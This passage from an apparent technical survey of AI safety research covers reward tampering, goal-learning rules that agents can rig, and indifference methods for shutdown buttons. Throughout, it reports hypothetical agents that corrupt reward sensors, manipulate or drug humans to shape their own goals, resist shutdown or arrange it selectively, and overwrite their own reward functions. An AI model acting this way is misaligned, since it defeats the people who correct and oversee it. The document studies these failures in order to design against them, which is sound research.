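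The swap passes in the lost position only if the two candidates are equally likely. The agent then gains nothing on average by swapping, but nothing prevents it from doing so. If it does, it will receive the judge's honest −1 as a 1, and Q will assign probability 1 to the claim that the agent ought to lose.

### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter also tested the repair in a small simulation. Its world had five ordinary states and four possible sensor conditions: accurate, reversed in sign, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. That made 20 combined states, and the agent could move directly to any of them. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and Q covered 10 utility functions made from constants, straight lines and sine waves.

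A plain reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The repaired agent chose only from the allowed states, and under most parameter settings all of those states had accurate sensors. The reversed sensor usually failed the test because the prior over goals was lopsided, which is also why the swap fails in the chess example.

The simulation gives little evidence about how well the test would work if P and Q came from separate sources. Everitt and Hutter generated P's reward predictions from a prior over the same 10 utility functions, so a goal model that agreed with P was certain to exist.

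### How much agreement the repair needs

Some assumption about the sensor is unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that if there is no limit on how rewards can be corrupted, no agent can outperform one that acts at random. Everitt and Hutter assume that P and Q agree wherever the sensor is undisturbed, and they describe how to build a Q that satisfies this assumption.

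The designer finds a few states in which the sensor is certainly honest, perhaps by running the agent under supervision. In each of these states, P's probability for a given reward must equal the total prior probability of the candidates that would give that reward. This gives linear equations for the prior Q(u), which the designer can solve exactly or by least squares. In the chess example, one lost position with an honest sensor is enough. P assigns probability 2/3 to a reward of −1, and only u₁ gives −1, so Q(u₁) must be 2/3. The neutral position would not help, because both candidates give it 0. In the simulation, two well-chosen states were enough to recover the prior over all 10 functions.

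In a realistic system no prior may fit P's predictions exactly. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much an approximate match would weaken their result. For a single decision, their formulas give at least part of an answer. In any state, the difference between the unrestricted score and the score under the prior is

Σᵣ [P(r | s) − Q(r | s)] · r

provided Q gives some probability to every reward P expects. Suppose the test tolerates tampering that moves a probability of δ from −1 to 1 in the lost position. The score for losing rises from −1/3 to −1/3 + 2δ, so the agent loses on purpose once δ exceeds 1/6. That is a comfortable margin, but it exists only because the honest options were far apart. If two honest options were nearly tied, a much smaller tolerance could decide between them.

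An exact test has the opposite problem because it considers every state an action might lead to, however improbable. A tiny chance that a fault disturbs the sensor would disqualify an otherwise honest action. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the condition could hold on average over states, but they don't work out what that would permit.

The choice of candidate goals also matters. Suppose one candidate is to maximize the reported reward. Every report, honest or false, fits this goal, so no evidence can rule it out, and the agent may then want to tamper with the sensor as an end in itself. Everitt and Hutter avoid this by using only candidates whose values don't depend on the sensor's condition. They also show that a small dependence does limited harm, because if the sensor's condition can change a utility function's value by at most ε, it can change an action's score by at most ε.

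### Conservation of expected ethics

The main step in the proof, that the expected posterior equals the prior, adapts an earlier proposal. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, suggested requiring that no action change the expected future probability of any candidate goal:

E[future Q(u) | a] = Q(u) for every action a and every candidate u

He called this conservation of expected ethics. It constrains goals the way the principle of Reflection constrains beliefs, and an agent with separate models P and Q can violate it.

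Armstrong's example is an agent that gives even odds to two goals, making cakes and causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which goal is right before it acts. If it expects each answer half the time, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Without asking, its best option is to cause three deaths, which is worth only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent asks.

Now suppose P predicts with certainty that the answer will be "cake", while Q stays at even odds until the answer arrives. Asking is now worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask and causes three deaths. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3, and the agent would give up as much as 1.5 to have somebody confirm that cake is right. In both cases asking moves the expected probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 1, which the condition forbids. An agent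 that met the condition would have raised its estimate as soon as it could predict the answer.

But Armstrong shows that the condition can hold while the incentive remains. Suppose the agent can make three of whichever thing is easy or one of whichever is hard. It doesn't yet know which is which, but it will find out before it acts. It expects to make three of the easy thing, with an even chance that this is the right goal, so its expected value is 1.5. A reliable informant offers to tell it that the right goal is the hard one. After hearing this, the agent would make one of the right thing, for a value of 1, so it prefers not to listen. The informant's statement leaves cake and death each with an expected probability of 0.5, but it changes the probability of each goal given which one is easy.

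Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it holds given any fact h:

E[future Q(u | h) | a] = Q(u | h)

Everitt and Hutter's test already partly achieves this, because it applies to each possible state separately. If the state includes which option is easy, the informant's statement fails the test. Armstrong doubts that anyone knows how to design an agent that meets the stronger condition in general, and suspects it may be too strict to be useful.

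Armstrong offers a different repair, which compensates the agent for changing its goal. When the agent switches from utility function u to v, the designer adds a constant to its utility. The constant is the utility the agent expected under u without the switch, minus the utility it expects under v after the switch. In the first cake example, the agent expects 1.5 if its goal never changes and 1 if it learns that cake is right, so it receives 0.5 when it switches. Its total is 1.5 either way, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question, but it also has no incentive to learn the answer. Armstrong also points out that the agent would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain under its present goal.

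### Unbiased evidence that is worthless

Keeping the average fixed prevents an agent from favouring one answer, but it doesn't make the answer true. In *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, Armstrong lists five things an AI might do when two goals are equally likely and people's answers decide between them. It can choose not to ask, ask casually or ask emphatically. It can also build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or one that predicts people's answers and rewires them to give the opposite. All five conserve expected ethics. The robots do terrible harm but, in the terms Armstrong and colleagues later introduced, they don't rig the learning process.

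Both robots would pass Everitt and Hutter's test, because for either robot P and Q both assign each answer a probability of one half. Their framework allows r to be a person's answer instead of a reward, and they expect the repair to work in that case too.

The agent has no motive to build the robots if it makes only a single decision, but it may have one if it can act on the answer. Suppose it must choose between two projects, each worth 1 under one goal and nothing under the other. People know the right goal and will report it if the agent doesn't interfere with them. Asking them takes time, which reduces the project's value by 0.1, while getting an answer from either robot reduces it by 0.05.

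| Action | Agent's score | Real expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Don't ask | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rewire people at random | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Rewire people to give the opposite answer | 0.95 | −0.05 |

A manufactured answer has the same effect on Q as a real one, so the agent takes whichever is easier to get. In the last row, the agent always chooses the wrong project.

The agent uses Q to judge how well informed it is, but it can't detect from Q that an answer is random. P includes what the robot has done to people, and the agent doesn't use that information in this judgment. The agent may therefore tamper with signals pointlessly, which Everitt and Hutter hoped it would avoid. They expect an agent to prefer being better informed, and they note that changing a signal can never make it more informative.

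### Tampering over many decisions

The 2016 theorem covers one action and one reward, so it doesn't apply to an agent that goes on to use what it has learned. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, extend the test to agents that learn and act over many steps. Q is now a reward predictor, a component that learns the true reward function R from training data supplied by a person. A policy π passes if, for every candidate R,

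Q(R | history so far) = E[Q(R | history so far and future data)]

where the average on the right uses P's predictions of what will happen under π.

Without a restriction like this, an agent may gain a great deal by corrupting the data. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a reward predictor that works as a lookup table and always returns the latest entry. Suppose the true reward is always below 1/2. A policy that keeps writing a reward of 1 into the table for whatever the agent is currently doing will score more than twice as high as any policy that leaves the data alone.

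Their theorem compares two policies that lead to the same actions and observations with the same probabilities but feed different data to the reward predictor. If both satisfy the condition, they receive the same score, so the agent has no direct incentive to corrupt its data. The proof requires the equality to hold separately for each possible future sequence of actions and observations, but the equation above only requires it to hold on average. The averaged version would not rule out the kind of statement that defeated Armstrong's first condition.

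An agent may also prefer a policy that corrupts data for some other reason, such as that rewiring people is easier. Everitt and Hutter call this an indirect incentive, and the theorem doesn't exclude it. They are most worried about corruption that reinforces itself. For example, an action might change the next batch of training data so that repeating the action is rated highest, and an agent that tried it once could go on repeating it forever. Their main defence is to collect feedback about situations other than the one the agent is in, so that the reward predictor can check sources against each other. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* likewise finds that agents can avoid the problem if their data allow enough cross-checking.

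The test can also reject honest policies when P knows more about the goal than Q does. Suppose the chess agent's planning model P has learned from earlier games that the judge always gives −1 for a loss, while Q still gives u₁ a probability of 2/3. An honest loss would certainly raise that probability to 1, so it fails the test even though nobody has touched the sensor. If P can predict everything Q will learn, the test rejects every policy that teaches Q something, which may be every policy available.

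Everitt and Hutter mention a partial remedy: compare Q's expected future belief with the belief it would reach under some default policy, instead of with its current belief. If the default policy involves losing honestly, an honest loss passes again. But the designer then has to find a default policy that is informative and free of manipulation.

Everitt and Hutter also consider giving the agent a single distribution for both planning and goals. Every policy then passes the test automatically, but full Bayesian reasoning with such a distribution often takes too much computation. With the test, the parts stay separate, but each must still reason by Bayes' rule. Everitt and Hutter don't think it is clear which design would be easier to build.

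## How a goal-learning rule that is sound under one prior fails under another

Everitt and Hutter deal with tampering by restricting the actions an agent may take. The alternative is to restrict how the agent learns its goal, so that no action can bias what it learns toward a convenient goal. Armstrong and colleagues study what such a learning rule requires when an agent learns its goal while pursuing it. In one failure they mention, an algorithm asks a user for a secret password and is indirectly rewarded when the user enters it correctly, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

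### A child who asks one parent

The main example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, and the answer becomes the child's goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so R_B, the reward function for becoming a banker, is worth 10, and R_D, the reward function for becoming a doctor, is worth 1. Whichever parent the child asks, the goal model sets Q(R_B | h) to 1 if the answer was "banker" and 0 if it was "doctor".

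The planning model P gives probabilities for what each parent would say. Let BD be the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and define BB, DB and DD in the same way. Whether the rule is sound depends on which of these worlds P allows.

| What P expects | Chance the mother says "banker" | Chance the father says "banker" | The rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree: BB or DD, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
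| The answers are independent: all four worlds equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents differ: BD for certain | 1 | 0 | riggable |

If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals which world the child is in. If the child knows that they disagree, it learns nothing by asking. Its choice of parent then determines its career, and it picks the mother because 10 is more than 1.

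To define these terms, let e(h) = Σ_R Q(R | h) · R be the average goal after a complete history h. A rule is unriggable if, after every partial history hₘ, the sum

Σₕ P(h | hₘ, π) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable. With independent answers, the sum is half of R_B plus half of R_D whichever parent the child asks. When the parents are known to differ, it is R_B for the mother and R_D for the father.

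A rule is uninfluenceable if it does no more than uncover a fact about the environment. There must be a function η(R | μ) that gives each goal a probability in each environment μ, such that

Q(R | h) = Σ_μ η(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can change what it knows about μ, but not which goal belongs to μ. Since the agent's expected posterior over environments equals its prior, every uninfluenceable rule is unriggable.

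No such η exists when the parents' answers are independent. If the mother says "banker", the worlds BB and BD remain possible and R_B is certain, so η must give R_B a probability of 1 in BD. If the father says "doctor", BD and DD remain possible and R_D is certain, so η must also give R_D a probability of 1 in BD.

### What a check under one prior establishes

Both definitions contain P as well as Q, so soundness depends on the two models together, though Armstrong and colleagues don't put it this way. A designer who checks the child's rule on the assumption that the parents agree hasn't shown whether it is sound for a child who plans knowing that they differ. Q is the same in both cases, so no test of the goal model alone could distinguish them.

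Only a rule that ignores the parents' answers is unriggable under every prior. If P assigns probability 1 to BD, an unriggable rule must give the same goal after "banker" from the mother as after "doctor" from the father. If P assigns probability 1 to DD, it must give the same goal after "doctor" from either parent. A rule that is unriggable under both priors must therefore give the same goal whether the mother says "banker" or "doctor", and the same argument applies to the father's answer.

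An agent can move from one prior to another just by learning. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a robot with the child's problem finds a parent's diary before asking anyone. Suppose the parents' answers are independent and the diary shows that the mother would say "banker". Asking her would score 10 and asking the father would score 5.5, so the robot can rig the result by choosing whom to ask. If the parents were sure to agree, the diary would change the robot's expectations about both answers equally, so the choice would make no difference. Strictly speaking, a robot that might find such a diary never had an unriggable rule, because the definition has to hold after every partial history. A designer who left the diary out of the model would not notice this problem.

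P can also be wrong in the other direction. A child who wrongly believes that its parents agree has no motive to choose between them, but its career still depends on which one it happens to ask. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* warns that if the goal can be influenced, a prior that denies this makes strange assumptions about the environment and may lead to unsafe or very inefficient behaviour. The commenter couldn't find a toy example that made the danger clear, though the two parents are a mild one.

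It is hard to tell by intuition which rules are sound. The same essay describes an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death and can ask two guards, one honest and one a liar. If the AI picks a guard at random and believes the answer, it is following a proper learning process, even though half the answers are false. A more careful rule is to believe a guard only once the AI is sure that guard is honest. But an AI that is almost sure, and expects an inconvenient answer, can stop investigating just short of certainty. It could also use the delay to take control of the honest guard.

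### Influences that cancel out

Like conservation of expected ethics, unriggability only concerns averages, so an agent can still manipulate an unriggable rule. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal without changing which side it will play. Whether or not it does, "white wins" is its goal with probability 1/2, so the rule is unriggable. But losing a competitive game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent reverses the goal and then loses.

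Armstrong's earlier requirement that the expected goal stay fixed given any further fact would rule this out, because once we know how the coin will land, the reversal changes the goal completely. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests that the paper's condition on averages is like a drug having zero average effect in a medical trial, while uninfluenceability is like the drug having zero effect on each patient. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, although it affects every patient. Similarly, with independent parents, the choice of parent determines whether the child becomes a banker or a doctor in BD and has the opposite effect in DB, so the two effects cancel on average.

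Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable rule, there is an uninfluenceable rule with the same average goal after every history, if we can replace the set of environments with a larger one that predicts the same observations. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that has already chosen the robot's career and will possess whichever parent the robot asks. The robot asks only one question, and the chance of each answer is the same with the ghost as with two independent parents, so the robot behaves the same way in both cases.

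Predicting the same answers doesn't make the ghost real, and it still matters which parent the robot asks if one is right and the other wrong. The goals in the equivalent rule can also be odd. In one construction for independent parents, the goal in BB is 1.5·R_B − 0.5·R_D, which gives the child a reason to do badly as a doctor. The goal in BD is an even mixture of R_B and R_D. If the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely and their goals average to R_B, as the original rule requires.

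### Losing by every candidate goal

A riggable rule can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every goal it might learn. Suppose the agent knows the parents differ, and asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 under either goal.

| Action | Value under R_B | Value under R_D | Goal the child ends up with | Child's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
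| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

Both goals favour asking the father, but the child compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother.

A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a case with the same structure. If an agent gives someone heroin without asking, it will see their ecstasy and conclude that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking first is worth 7. If it asks, the person will say no, and the agent will conclude that giving heroin is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is better under both conclusions, but the agent gives the heroin because it expects 5 from doing so and only 1 from asking.

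Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if another policy is guaranteed to do better under every candidate goal. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable rule never does this. A rule is riggable if and only if we can swap its candidate goals for others, without changing the rule's structure, so that the best policy does sacrifice reward with certainty. So whether a riggable agent makes such a sacrifice depends on which goals it is learning about.

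If the rule is riggable, there is a last point at which two actions, a and b, lead to different average goals, R₁ after a and R₂ after b. The proof replaces the goals so that b is worth exactly 1 more than a under every goal. Suppose a is worth 1 and b is worth 2 under the new R₁, while a is worth −1 and b is worth 0 under the new R₂. The agent scores a by R₁, which gives 1, and b by R₂, which gives 0, so it chooses a even though b is worth more under every goal.

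This agent is still coherent, like any final-estimate agent. Its utility function over histories assigns a value of 9 to asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues point out that one can't tell from this combined function whether the rule behind it is riggable. The sacrifice matters only to someone who wanted the agent to pursue one of the candidate goals.

### The gridworld results

Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example in a small gridworld. From the starting square, the money is one step north, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Taking the money is worth 10 under R_B, and taking the stethoscope is worth 1 under R_D. Each step costs 0.1. The agent can also go straight to either object without asking, in which case Q gives each goal a probability of 1/2.

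The researchers compared a standard agent, which uses this rule, with a counterfactual agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would have said. Both agents learned their policies by trial and error, over 1,000 training runs for each set-up. They treated the mother's answer as the correct goal when calculating the true values.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own score | Its true value | Counterfactual agent |
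|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent makes a five-step trip to ask her, because Q gives R_B full weight only after she has spoken. Going straight to the money is better under both goals, so asking her is a sacrifice with certainty. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids them because asking would change its goal from an even mixture to R_D. It takes the money instead and scores 4.9 by its mixed goal, although the true value of the trip is −0.1.

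The result for independent answers depends more on the test's setup. The standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and he disagrees with the mother half the time. The agent scores 2.45 rather than 5.2 only because the test counts the mother's answer as correct, which the counterfactual agent's rule also assumes. If the test had counted the father's answer as correct instead, the standard agent would have done better than the counterfactual one.

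The case in which both parents would say "doctor" shows that agreement between them isn't enough, because P's prediction must also match the weights Q uses when nobody has asked. If the parents agree and P gives "banker" a probability of p, asking the father scores 9.7p + 0.7(1 − p), or 0.7 + 9p, while taking the money without asking scores 4.9. The agent therefore stops asking once p falls below about 0.47, so in this gridworld a gap of less than 0.04 between the two models is enough to change what the agent does. Armstrong and colleagues leave to later work whether "almost unriggable" rules could be a useful compromise.

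### Learning what people would have said

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general repair. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions for an agent whose reward function is written on paper in an envelope. An agent told to maximise what someone wrote there an hour ago can't influence its goal. An agent told to maximise what the envelope will contain in an hour can write the message itself. An agent told to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on gains nothing by writing a message.

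To apply this to any rule Q, the designer picks a fixed default policy d and defines the goal in each environment as the one Q would have produced if the agent had followed d:

η(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | d, μ) · Q(R | h)

The agent then averages η over environments, using P's current probabilities, which makes the resulting rule uninfluenceable by construction. In the gridworld, d goes straight to the mother, so the agent has to work out what she would say. It can ask her, or skip the visit if P already predicts the answer.

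The repair works for any prior because it rebuilds the goal model from P, but this also means that an error in P becomes an error in the goal. Suppose P assigns probability 1 to both parents saying "doctor" when both would actually say "banker". The counterfactual agent goes straight to the stethoscope without asking anyone and gets −0.1. The standard agent would take the money and get 9.9, though only by luck.

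P must also predict what would happen if the agent followed d, which the agent can't observe directly when it doesn't follow d, as is usually the case. Everitt and colleagues explain that the agent can still learn this if the processes that turn people's behaviour into a goal are learnable and work the same way in the actual and hypothetical worlds. For example, an agent that has seen how a user responds to visits can predict how the user would have responded to another visit. That prediction becomes less reliable if the agent's actions have changed the user or the world too much. Unlike agents that plan in a deliberately false world, this agent predicts the results of its actions in the actual world and uses the hypothetical one only to find its goal.

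As with Everitt and Hutter's partial remedy, the designer has to find a suitable default policy, and the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy. Armstrong and colleagues add that the designer of an uninfluenceable rule must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". They think a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

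Another repair, which is purely algebraic, adjusts the learned goals after each observation so that their average no longer depends on the policy. As in the proof about unriggable rules, the result can be a goal such as 1.5 times one reward function minus half of another. An agent with that goal would work against the second reward function, even though the original rule might have assigned it as the goal.

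### Designs that give an agent a reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues analyze the problem with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect an agent's decisions, its rewards and other facts. An agent can gain by changing something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. If every path from the thing to a reward passes through one of the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to change it is to make it more informative. Because an arrow marks only a possible influence, a diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one exists.

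They apply this to their grid world of rocks and diamonds, where the agent can visit the user for a correction or stand on certain squares to change its reward function directly.

| Design | Possible incentive | Best behaviour in the grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it later receives | To change the reward function | Makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then gathers both |
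| Current-estimate agent that plans around changes to its goal | To preserve the reward function | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Current-estimate agent that ignores such changes | None | Accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |
| Infers the user's intended reward function from feedback | To make the feedback more informative | Visits a trustworthy user early and gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual agent | To learn what the user would have chosen | Gathers diamonds |

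These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that its value in a given state does not depend on later versions of the function. For every design in the table that may have its own incentive beyond maximising received reward, they also assume that the reward function or the feedback carries no information about how the world works. Everitt and colleagues describe how these assumptions can fail. An agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate, or to see how the user reacts.

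They call the last two designs uninfluenceable, meaning that the expected output of the learning process doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Armstrong and colleagues call that property unriggable and use "uninfluenceable" for a stricter one, which they say both designs also have. The names for the misbehaviour vary as well. Everitt and colleagues use "feedback tampering" when an agent influences the training of its reward function. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) prefers "feedback gaming" for language models that manipulate users into giving good ratings, because these models seem to exploit a flaw in the ratings without changing users' values.

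The agent that infers the intended reward function uses the same distribution to predict the world and to interpret feedback, so it has no separate Q to exploit. In an exchange quoted in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Rohin Shah similarly argues that an acting system can trick a goal-estimating system only if the estimator is badly calibrated or the actor has learned something the estimator hasn't. A single Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward under its prior can't trick itself in this way.

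The essay replies that a rule may look like Bayesian updating without being Bayesian. For example, a rule that starts with even odds on cake and death and then updates on whatever the programmer says is entirely riggable. The essay adds that an agent whose two parts share all the facts can still end up with a bad goal. Both parts might learn that people refuse heroin when asked but request more after receiving it, and then agree on a reward function that favours giving it to them. Shah accepts that a bad prior or update rule can cause such harm, and claims only that the harm would not come from rigging.

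An agent that cannot influence its goal may still manipulate people, even if it makes no bad inference. One example, from the comment under *Learning and manipulating learning*, is a rule that always assigns the goal of maximising how much the human teacher smiles. The rule ignores all evidence, so it is uninfluenceable under every prior, but it gives the agent a strong incentive to inject the teacher with drugs that cause smiling. Everitt and colleagues similarly worry that an agent that does learn may interrogate the user by force to get the answer to its question sooner, even though it gains nothing by changing that answer.

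## Agents designed to plan with a deliberately false model

The conflicts between models described so far were all mistakes, but a designer may also want an agent to plan with a model that is wrong in one chosen respect. With almost any goal, an agent can achieve more if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Designers can't easily list and forbid every way it might do this. But an agent that plans as though nobody will ever use the off switch gains nothing directly by controlling the switch.

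### Ignoring an event by fixing its reward

A designer can get this behaviour without corrupting the agent's beliefs. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call it effective disbelief. Let Z be the event the agent should ignore, and let z be its probability under P, which must be the same for every policy. The agent receives a constant c if Z happens and its ordinary reward R if it doesn't. The value of a policy π is then

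V(π) = z · c + (1 − z) · E[R | not Z, π]

The agent can't change z or c, so it picks the policy with the highest E[R | not Z, π]. An agent certain that Z would never happen would maximise the same average, and so make the same choices. P stays accurate because the designer has moved the false belief into the goal, using the method described earlier for rewriting beliefs as utilities.

Suppose Z is the event that a fair coin lands heads, and an agent is offered a bet that wins 1 on tails and loses 1,000 on heads. The bet's expected value is −499.5. An agent that thinks heads is impossible accepts, because it expects to win 1. An agent that knows the coin is fair, but whose score on heads is c however much it loses, also accepts, because the bet raises its expected score from 0.5c to 0.5c + 0.5.

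The two agents behave differently if they can influence the coin. If c is 10, the agent with the fixed reward scores 5.5 by taking the bet, but 10 by making the coin land heads every time. It would give up anything to do this, because the loss occurs when the coin lands heads, and its reward is fixed in that case. An agent that really believed the coin would not land heads would give up nothing to do this. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require Z to be unriggable, the same condition applied to goals in the previous section.

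### Wristbands and drinks

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the method with a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. Half the attendees are adults, and an attendee's appearance matches their age group two-thirds of the time. The robot can give a wristband, withhold it, or ask for ID, which reduces its reward by 1. A human then checks a random 1 per cent of attendees, corrects any wrong decision and deducts 1 from the robot's reward for it. At the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for serving somebody without one.

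The robot gives everybody a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. This earns an average of 0.99 per attendee, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to people who look like adults.

To prevent this, the designer lets Z be "no human checks this attendee" and sets c to 0. The robot now acts as though a human will check everyone:

| Attendee | Robot's action | Score with a 1 per cent chance of a check | Score if a check is certain |
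|---|---|---|---|
| Looks adult | Give wristband | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Looks adult | Withhold it | 0 | 0 |
| Looks adult | Ask for ID | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Looks under 18 | Give wristband | 0.99 | −0.33 |
| Looks under 18 | Withhold it | 0 | 0 |
| Looks under 18 | Ask for ID | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The robot therefore gives wristbands only to people who look like adults. The false belief makes occasional checks as effective as checking everyone, provided the robot can't influence who gets checked. The belief doesn't improve the robot's ability to judge ages, so about a third of the wristbands still go to people under 18.

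Armstrong and O'Rourke add that if the agent's model differs from the true one, the designer must build the reward from the agent's model. The wristband robot, for example, often can't tell whether a human has checked an attendee, so its reward has to weight each history by the probability that a check took place. If looks are right two-thirds of the time, this weight averages 1 per cent whatever the robot does. But if the designer calculates the weights from the two-thirds figure while the robot thinks looks are always right, the robot will predict that the weight for an adult-looking attendee averages about 0.7 per cent if it gives the wristband and 1.3 per cent if it withholds it. The robot then expects its actions to change a quantity that was supposed to be fixed, so the proof no longer applies to it.

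### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

A fixed reward for shutdown won't work because an agent can usually make its own shutdown more or less likely. The agent will try to prevent shutdown if the reward is too low and cause it if the reward is too high. An older method, described in Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), adjusts the reward to match what the agent stands to lose. In worlds where some event X happens, Armstrong subtracts the utility the agent expected given X and adds the utility it expected without X. The agent then expects the same utility either way, so it has no incentive to change the probability of X.

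Armstrong recommends using something like a quantum measurement for X, so that the probability of X stays constant. If the agent learned in advance that X was certain, the formula would average over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply a version of this to an off switch. The agent takes an action a, people either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Let u be its normal utility function and s one that rewards shutting down. The combined utility is u if nobody presses the button and s + f(a) if somebody does, where

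f(a) = E[u | not pressed, a] − E[s | pressed, a]

Once somebody has pressed the button, f(a) is a constant, so the agent maximises s and shuts down. Before that, the second term of f(a) cancels what the agent expects from shutting down, and the first adds what it would expect from carrying on. An action is therefore worth E[u | not pressed, a], however likely a press is. Soares and colleagues conclude that the agent acts exactly like one that has utility u and believes nobody will press the button.

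The designer also has to calculate the compensation using the agent's own model. If the designer calculates that continuing to run is worth 10 but the agent expects 12, compensation of 10 leaves the agent 2 short, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown.

### Managing the news

Even exact compensation leaves a more serious problem. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent assumes the button is not pressed, which under this plan means the coin landed heads, so it scores the plan at 10 and builds the arm. In general, such an agent may take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

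Requiring the event to be unriggable doesn't prevent this. Suppose a machine will press the button half the time, and the agent can choose whether it does so at random or only when a coin lands tails. The event is unriggable because the probability of a press is one half either way. But the average reward given no press is 5 if the machine presses at random and 10 if it presses on tails. An agent with effective disbelief in the press therefore makes the machine press on tails, and unriggable goals have the same loophole.

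Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which recommends actions that would be good news even if they don't cause the good result. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem. The agent would consider what would happen if pressing the button had no effect, instead of what is likely given that nobody presses it.

### Learning in one world and planning in another

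Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, designs agents of this kind by describing each with two diagrams, a learning world and a planning world. The agent acts and collects observations in the learning world, and a machine learning system uses those observations to build an accurate predictive model. The planning world is a copy of that model that the designer has changed. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and then performs it in the learning world. In this report's terms, learning improves an accurate P, and the planner uses an edited version.

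One of Holtman's agents has a stop button that works in the learning world but does nothing in the planning world. The agent has no direct reason to prevent anyone from pressing it, since its plans continue as normal after a press. It also has no reason to build the arm in the coin example, because a press doesn't remove the bad outcome from the average, so the agent scores 5 with or without the arm.

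The same method can protect corrections to an agent's goal. Holtman describes an agent with a terminal through which people can update its reward function, which currently counts new paperclips. In one time step, the agent can either make 10 paperclips or enter a reward function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step. An agent that plans with an unedited model scores each future step by the function the terminal will hold at that step. Entering the new function earns it nothing in the first step but an enormous reward in the next, so it would rewrite its own goal even with only a 1 per cent chance of success.

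In the edited planning world, the current reward function applies to every future step, whatever happens to the terminal. Entering the huge function there means making 10 fewer paperclips for no gain, so the agent makes paperclips. When people update the function, the agent builds a new planning world around the new function. This is the current-estimate agent that ignores changes to its goal, the one that accepted the user's correction in the grid world of rocks and diamonds.

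Holtman had previously designed an agent with the same behaviour by adding a compensation term to its reward, but needed dense proofs to establish its properties. The indifference is easy to see in the diagram of the planning world, because no path of arrows runs through the terminal's future signal to a reward.

### What the agent neglects

An agent that ignores the button has no reason to keep it working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes control software for heavy construction machinery. It won't sacrifice any part of its normal goal to make the machinery stop when somebody presses the button, however dangerous the machinery would be after a shutdown. Holtman's agents have the same weakness when they build other agents, because a stop button contributes nothing to the goal in the planning world. He considers the general problem of stopping such sub-agents unsolved.

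A commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference*, an essay on compensating agents for changes to their goals, objects that an indifferent agent will not resist changes made by a saboteur or by accident. The author replies that the agent is indifferent only to changes made through specified processes, such as certain conversations with certain people, and will resist any others. The designer therefore has to specify those processes correctly.

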